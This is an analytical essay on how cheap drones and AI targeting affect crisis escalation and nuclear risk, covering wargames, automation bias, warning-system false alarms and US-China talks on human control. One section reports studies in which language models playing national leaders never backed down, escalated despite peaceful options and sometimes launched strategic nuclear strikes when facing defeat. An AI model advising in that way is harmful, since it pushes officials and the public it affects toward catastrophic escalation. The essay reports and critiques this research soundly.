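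This kind of restraint could matter in a nuclear crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and the United States nearly struck Cuba in response. If the plane had carried no pilot, President Kennedy would probably have felt less pressure to retaliate.

The experiments have limits. The players were mostly military staff rather than presidents, and no opposing team responded to their plans. More importantly for cheap munitions, the players were reacting to the loss of their own reconnaissance drone, not to an attack by someone else's. A one-way attack drone destroys itself by design, so its loss gives the owner no reason to retaliate. The country it hits may have strong reasons to do so. If a $35,000 drone kills soldiers in their barracks, their government is unlikely to respond mildly just because the drone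 had no pilot.

Saveleva Dovgal, an independent analyst writing for the Russian International Affairs Council, offers a counterexample. In March 2023 a Russian fighter intercepted an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea. The United States said the fighter had dumped fuel on the drone and made it crash, summoned the Russian ambassador, and warned of unintended escalation. Russia denied using weapons or touching the drone. Saveleva Dovgal considers this a sharp rise in tension between two nuclear powers. That may be true, but the United States responded with a diplomatic protest, as most of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams would have predicted.

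### More clashes, but smaller ones?

States that fear losses less could also clash more often. In an earlier version of his paper, Lin-Greenberg (2018) argued that drones make states use force more often but help keep each crisis from growing. He later wrote in a book, quoted by Seed Daily, that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". An enemy who expects no retaliation for shooting down a drone may shoot down more of them, and he found some evidence of this in another wargame. The country losing the drones may then become less restrained, especially if it has few to lose.

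The overall risk of war depends on the number of clashes and the chance that each leads to war. Suppose two rivals have four clashes a year, each with a 2 percent chance of leading to war. The yearly risk is roughly 8 percent. If drones triple the number of clashes but cut the chance per clash to 0.5 percent, the risk falls to about 6 percent. If they cut it only to 1 percent, the risk rises to about 12 percent. Nobody has measured either number for real rivals, so we can't tell from Lin-Greenberg's results whether drones raise or lower the overall risk.

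Drones may also be a weaker deterrent because losing them is less provocative. American troops stationed in an allied country help to deter an invasion partly because an attacker would have to kill some of them and would expect the United States to respond. An attacker who only has to destroy machines may expect a weaker response. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) found some support for this in a wargame and concluded that crewed systems may be better for deterrence.

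The players in that game could set their forces to different levels of autonomy, and they used the settings to signal resolve. But the machines acted so quickly that they caused escalation nobody had intended. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at recognising an enemy's signals, particularly attempts to de-escalate. It calls the study exploratory, and one wargame can show only that such an accident is plausible. Still, the game shows a problem that Lin-Greenberg's experiments leave out, because his teams had half an hour to talk before acting.

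### Speed, error and trust in the machine

AI targeting can increase the pace of strikes even if a person approves each one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that in the war with Iran, the Pentagon's Maven software reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Finding targets faster can use up munitions faster and leave less time to notice a mistake.

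Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that it won't have time to think carefully about whether to use nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the enemy's land, or give local commanders advance permission to fire. Either would make a false alarm more dangerous. People under time pressure also rely more on instinct.

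Errors are hard to rule out because there are almost no real nuclear attacks to train the software on, so developers have to use simulated ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system, which used no machine learning, signaled an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the warning was false and reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust the software more than Petrov trusted his system, or that there might be no officer at all.

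A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the time when it sounds the alarm. Suppose it detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack on any given day of a crisis is one in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9 percent.

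An officer who takes "99 percent accurate" to mean that the attack is 99 percent certain would be badly mistaken.

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in a machine. Horowitz gives the example of American Patriot crews in 2003, who shot down friendly aircraft after relying on software that misidentified them. Distrust can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

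Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and to judge it accurately only after long experience. He considers the early period of overconfidence the most dangerous for nuclear stability.

Training may shorten that period. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds. The cadets then received advice, some of it wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets' results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

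Cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public did. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested rather than still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that military education helps people trust AI the right amount.

The cadets also got 77 percent of the practice questions right, compared with 52 percent for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers. That could explain much of the difference in how often the two groups did so, but not the attention the cadets paid to testing. A tired officer who thinks missiles are on the way might also respond differently from a cadet in a classroom. Other research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation errors when the machine is almost always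 right, because they stop checking it. Better software could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

Horowitz also gives reasons for optimism. Armed forces want weapons that work, so they test them heavily, and they have good reason to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Software that detects a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. Nuclear powers already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so even a fast defeat might not surprise them into using nuclear weapons. He concludes that there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the argument.

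He predicts that governments that trust their second-strike forces will have little reason to take risks with AI, while more vulnerable ones, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may be tempted to automate. If he is right, cheap drones that threaten bombers, radars and mobile missiles could indirectly increase the danger of nuclear war by pushing the country under threat towards a faster and more automatic nuclear response.

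### Crises played by language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. No model gave way or withdrew, even under severe pressure, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. One model was passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat in games with a deadline.

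Older experiments had similar results. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which five language models ran eight simulated countries, and all five escalated even when peaceful options were available. Payne cites another study in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis and were easily swayed by how the researchers framed the scenario.

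These simulations are weak evidence about governments, because a model has no voters, generals or family, and nobody dies if it chooses badly. The results also depend heavily on the rules. Every one of Payne's games ended with a winner, which may have rewarded escalation. In the Heritage simulations described earlier, the American side seldom used nuclear weapons first. Newer models have also replaced the ones Payne tested.

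The results are more relevant to a government that asks a language model for advice during a crisis. A model that never recommends backing down would be dangerous if officials trusted it too much, and Payne's games give officials a reason to test for this before relying on a model.

### Do cheap weapons make wars longer?

Russia and Ukraine have been fighting for nearly five years. Cheap drones have helped both countries continue by substituting for some of their scarce missiles and artillery shells.

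Trinkunas and Lin explain that Putin's nuclear threats made the Biden administration more cautious about supplying advanced weapons, so Ukraine put more effort into building its own cruise missiles and heavy drones. They suggest the war may be an example of the stability-instability paradox, in which two sides that both fear nuclear war feel safer fighting below that level.

But it is hard to say how much longer the war has lasted because of drones. Without them, Ukraine might have lost sooner, or both sides might have run short and negotiated. Western aid, Russian mobilisation and the two governments' incompatible aims also kept the war going. Iran and Iraq fought for eight years in the 1980s without cheap attack drones. Drones also don't remove every limit, since an army still needs people to hold ground and fly most of the drones.

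Trump called off a major attack on Iran, probably in part because interceptors were in short supply, which suggests that shortages can keep leaders from attacking. Cheap weapons probably make it easier to continue a war that both sides already want to fight, but we can't estimate from the war in Ukraine alone how many months they add.

A longer war gives nuclear danger more time to arise. If the chance of nuclear use in each month is h, the chance that it happens at some point in n months is

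1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

With a monthly risk of 0.1 percent, the total is 1.2 percent after one year and 4.7 percent after four.

The monthly risk isn't constant, though. In Ukraine it was probably highest during the Russian retreats of autumn 2022. Suppose a six-month war ending in a rout carries a monthly risk of 1 percent, or 5.9 percent in total, and drones turn it into a stalemate with a monthly risk of 0.1 percent. The stalemate would have to last about five years to be as dangerous.

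These numbers are invented, but they show why a longer war isn't always more likely to turn nuclear. If drones prevent a nuclear-armed state from suffering a sudden defeat, the total nuclear risk may be lower despite the extra months of war, though many more people will die in the fighting. If drones only delay the defeat, the total includes the risks of both the long war and the defeat. A long war also leaves more time for attacks on bombers, radars and other parts of a nuclear force.

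### Keeping people in control

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. About 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which calls for training to reduce automation bias.

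A government may still see advantages in automation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked British members of parliament and samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO. They found some evidence that a nuclear threat is more believable if a machine will carry it out, because the leader can no longer back down, but the results were not consistent across their experiments. The automated threats also made the public more supportive of military spending. A leader who doubts that anyone believes his threats might nevertheless find automation attractive, and the Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind during the Cold War.

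Horowitz proposes an agreement on accidents with autonomous weapons, modelled on a Cold War deal that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid clashes at sea. Countries would share information about the systems they deploy, so that a malfunction would be less likely to be mistaken for an attack. The United States and China took a small step in that direction in September 2026, when they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios.

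Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

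Without a text, it isn't clear what either government has promised. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence for each target, or that he approves a list of 50 targets in a few minutes. It is also unclear whether the promise would let a drone's software finish an attack if the pilot selects a tank and then loses the link. Even a precise text would be hard to enforce, because observers can't tell from the outside how much of a weapon's behaviour is automatic. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons is narrower and clearer, but it doesn't cover the conventional strikes that might start a nuclear crisis, and neither understanding binds Russia.
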